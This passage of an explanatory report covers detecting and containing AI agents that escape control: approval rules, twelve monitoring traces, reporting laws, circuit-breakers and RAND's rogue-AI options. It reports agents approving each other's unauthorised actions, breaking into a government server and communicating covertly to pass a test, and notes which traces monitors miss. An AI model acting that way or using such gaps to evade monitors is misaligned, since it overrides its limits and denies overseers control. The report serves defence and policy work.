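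Independent approval means someone other than the agent decides whether an action goes ahead. The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or resetting a system. When the stakes are moderate, they suggest approval by several agents instead. The attack on Hugging Face gives reason to doubt this suggestion, because an agent that had paused over an unauthorised action got its "GO" from another agent. Copies of the same model may share the same fault, so their approval is hardly independent.

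Human approval takes time and attention, and people who must approve everything may stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Requiring approval for those would have interrupted agents about once in every 125 calls. That might be tolerable for one office assistant but not for a large group of agents making thousands of calls an hour.

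Physical systems also need a manual fallback so that people can restore service while the computers are still down. Operators need a way to know when to use it, such as a gauge that doesn't depend on the control network. A utility has to keep its hand controls working and its staff trained for an event that may never happen, and its customers ultimately pay for this.

The agencies list dozens of measures without estimating how much each would help or cost, so a small organisation may struggle to decide where to start. They recommend recording agents' reasoning and actions in logs the agents can't alter. But they warn that these logs are huge and repetitive, that tools may act outside the area an operator monitors, and that agents can work faster than people can follow. Until security practices mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of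 efficiency.

### Twelve traces that outsiders might detect

Outsiders can do some of the monitoring. In a study for Arcadia Impact, Bollinger and colleagues asked whether outsiders could detect loss of control from information that is public or nearly so. They reviewed research on AI safety, online investigation and cybersecurity, then interviewed 14 experts in these and related fields under the Chatham House Rule, which bars attributing remarks to individuals. The study identifies 12 traces and rates how feasible each is to monitor and how valuable it would be for detection.

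| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations shared by users in which an AI disobeys or manipulates | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run advanced models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide the extent of an AI's activity | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other infrastructure | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
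| Budgets, purchases and regulatory filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code, including leaked keys and signs of unapproved AI tools | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Weaknesses in a vendor's security before an agent is in use | Medium | Medium |
| Recurring habits in how agents set up infrastructure, such as preferred domain names | Medium | Medium |
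| Unusual sequences of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

The ratings are judgements, and some seem generous. The second trace fits the Medicare breach well, because breaking into a government server is far out of proportion to the task of looking up spending on medicines. But someone had to know both the task and the method to notice the mismatch. Services Australia could have seen an intruder at most, and only OpenAI had a record of the task.

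The study's summary also describes three detection priorities, including unexpected connections and copies, as possible without help from AI companies or national security agencies. But the table rates the feasibility of detecting unexpected connections and copies as low unless regulators provide access.

Outside monitoring has had some success. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience found its 698 incidents by collecting conversations that users had shared, the first trace in the table. Transluce, also an outside group, identified three of the attempted break-ins that OpenAI later confirmed.

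### Watching traffic to the companies that run advanced models

Bollinger and colleagues make their strongest case for the third trace. According to a cybersecurity director they interviewed, running an advanced model takes at least eight to 16 specialised processors, and some designs need 72 or more. Few companies run such models at scale. An agent without its own processors therefore has to send each step of its reasoning to one of those companies, and each request leaves a trace on the network. This dependence comes from a physical constraint, unlike an agent's writing style or working hours.

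The director called watching this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The study presents this as a finding in almost the same words, although it was one person's opinion. Other interviewees were less confident about automated detection. A security engineer said of years of attempts to flag abnormal behavior automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". A software engineer thought trying to tell agents from people by their technical traces was futile, and recommended watching for harmful activity whether an agent or a person was behind it.

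A rogue agent's requests to an AI company are hard to spot, mainly because many legitimate programs send requests too. A single agent would stand out only if it used the model at an unusual scale or time. AI companies are better placed than outsiders to detect and stop it, since they can see which account is responsible and cut it off.

This method would not have caught the agents in July either, because they ran on OpenAI's own computers and did not need to contact an outside AI company to use a model. Watching traffic is better suited to catching an agent that has left its developer's computers and depends on a commercial model. No public incident has yet involved such an agent.

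Agents that run entirely on local hardware are the clearest gap in monitoring. They send no requests to an AI company, and Bollinger and colleagues describe the traces visible from outside as "close to zero". Their interviewees were somewhat reassured by the weakness of local models. One said that models on consumer machines costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart", and expected rising hardware prices to push advanced AI further towards large cloud companies. Local models may not stay weak, however, because open-weight models are improving quickly. Many people also run models with weakened safeguards. The study cites a count of 8,608 collections of modified open-weight models, with 43.1 million downloads. These models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified versions.

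Bollinger and colleagues call their work exploratory. A small team completed it in 12 weeks alongside other jobs and interviewed the experts who were easiest to reach. The team adapted a method for profiling human attackers, and in June it had no confirmed real-world case of loss of control to test the result against. It concludes that public information can reveal suspicious patterns but isn't enough by itself to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

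### Duties to report incidents

In the United States, guidance on agents in critical infrastructure is mostly voluntary. In an opinion piece for HSToday, former CIA official Jennifer Ewbank calls for mandatory minimum standards, including a log of every action an agent takes on its own, a way for people to override important decisions, and isolation that limits the damage from a compromised agent.

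Developers of the most capable models do have reporting duties. Stix and colleagues note that loss of control appears in both California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the Californian law, which took effect in January 2026, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. No public account of the 2026 agent incidents describes any deaths or injuries, which helps explain why the Midas Project's founder said that American transparency laws wouldn't cover them.

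The European code sets shorter deadlines. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within two days if their model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

Short deadlines also cause problems, because an early report may be wrong and investigators have to write it while they are still trying to stop the agent. A brief first warning followed by a fuller report would reduce these problems.

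### Containing an agent and removing the threat

Gruetzemacher divides the response to loss of control into containment, which stops the harm from growing, and neutralisation, which removes the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions. Restarting too early can put defenders back where they began. OpenAI made this mistake in July, when it resumed its tests after an outage without dealing with the agents' unauthorised communication.

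Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents and escalation for an AI that deliberately resists control. Circuit-breakers are automatic, prepared in advance and easy to reset. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading passes a safety limit. A circuit-breaker should also fail safely, so that the AI loses its connection if the breaker stops working. In escalation, officials authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have checked that the threat is gone.

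He groups the measures into three classes by severity:

- Class 0 covers local measures, up to shutting down a single data centre.
- Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network.
- Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure such as power and industrial production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

OpenAI's response in July, which ended with the rebuilding of one cluster, stayed within Class 0 of Gruetzemacher's framework. He designed the framework for catastrophes much larger than this event.

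It may be hard to tell which kind of containment an incident needs. Responders would first have to know whether an AI was resisting them, and Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification. OpenAI's agents fitted neither category neatly in July, since they acted deliberately but mostly to pass a test. Circuit-breakers seem the better first response because responders can use them without knowing whether an AI is resisting. Gruetzemacher also considers them politically easier, and companies could install them now. However, a false alarm would stop legitimate work, and he considers automatic shutdown generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a mistake could be disastrous.

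He also argues for making society more resilient to the shutdown itself. Officials will be more willing to disconnect a network if they know that food, medicine and electricity will still reach people. Being able to run a water utility manually therefore shortens an outage and also makes it easier for officials to order a shutdown.

### RAND's assessment of global options

Most of these measures assume that defenders know where the AI is running. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three actions the United States might take alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat.

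One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics the AI needs. Covering just a tenth of the world's land with strong enough pulses might take about 150 detonations. Buildings would shield many computers, while the damage to electricity grids could leave people less able to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer doubts this would be viable.

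Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete. The internet has no central switch, and it has more than 1,500 active exchange points, where different companies' networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Many of the organisations that run it are outside the United States. Even a partial shutdown could badly disrupt banking, public safety and the control of critical infrastructure. A shutdown would also only contain the AI, and people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

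Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. One type of program would spread quickly and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while another would find and delete the rogue AI. These tools seem relatively more promising to him, partly because defenders could give them whole data centres to run on. But they remain speculative. A program restrained enough to stay under human control might be too weak to win, and removing those restraints could turn it into a second rogue AI.

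Vermeer concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention essential. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and international cooperation improvised during a crisis, so his conclusion doesn't cover them. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the paper, points out that disrupting a network can help even if it doesn't shut down completely. The options look poor mainly because they would be used only after the AI had spread.

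Planning beforehand could let countries take coordinated local and national action instead of relying on one government to do something drastic. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), another RAND study, also recommends that governments strengthen the protection of model weights. Some preparation is more routine, such as staffing an emergency contact around the clock, as the New York Fed has done since the Bangladesh Bank theft.
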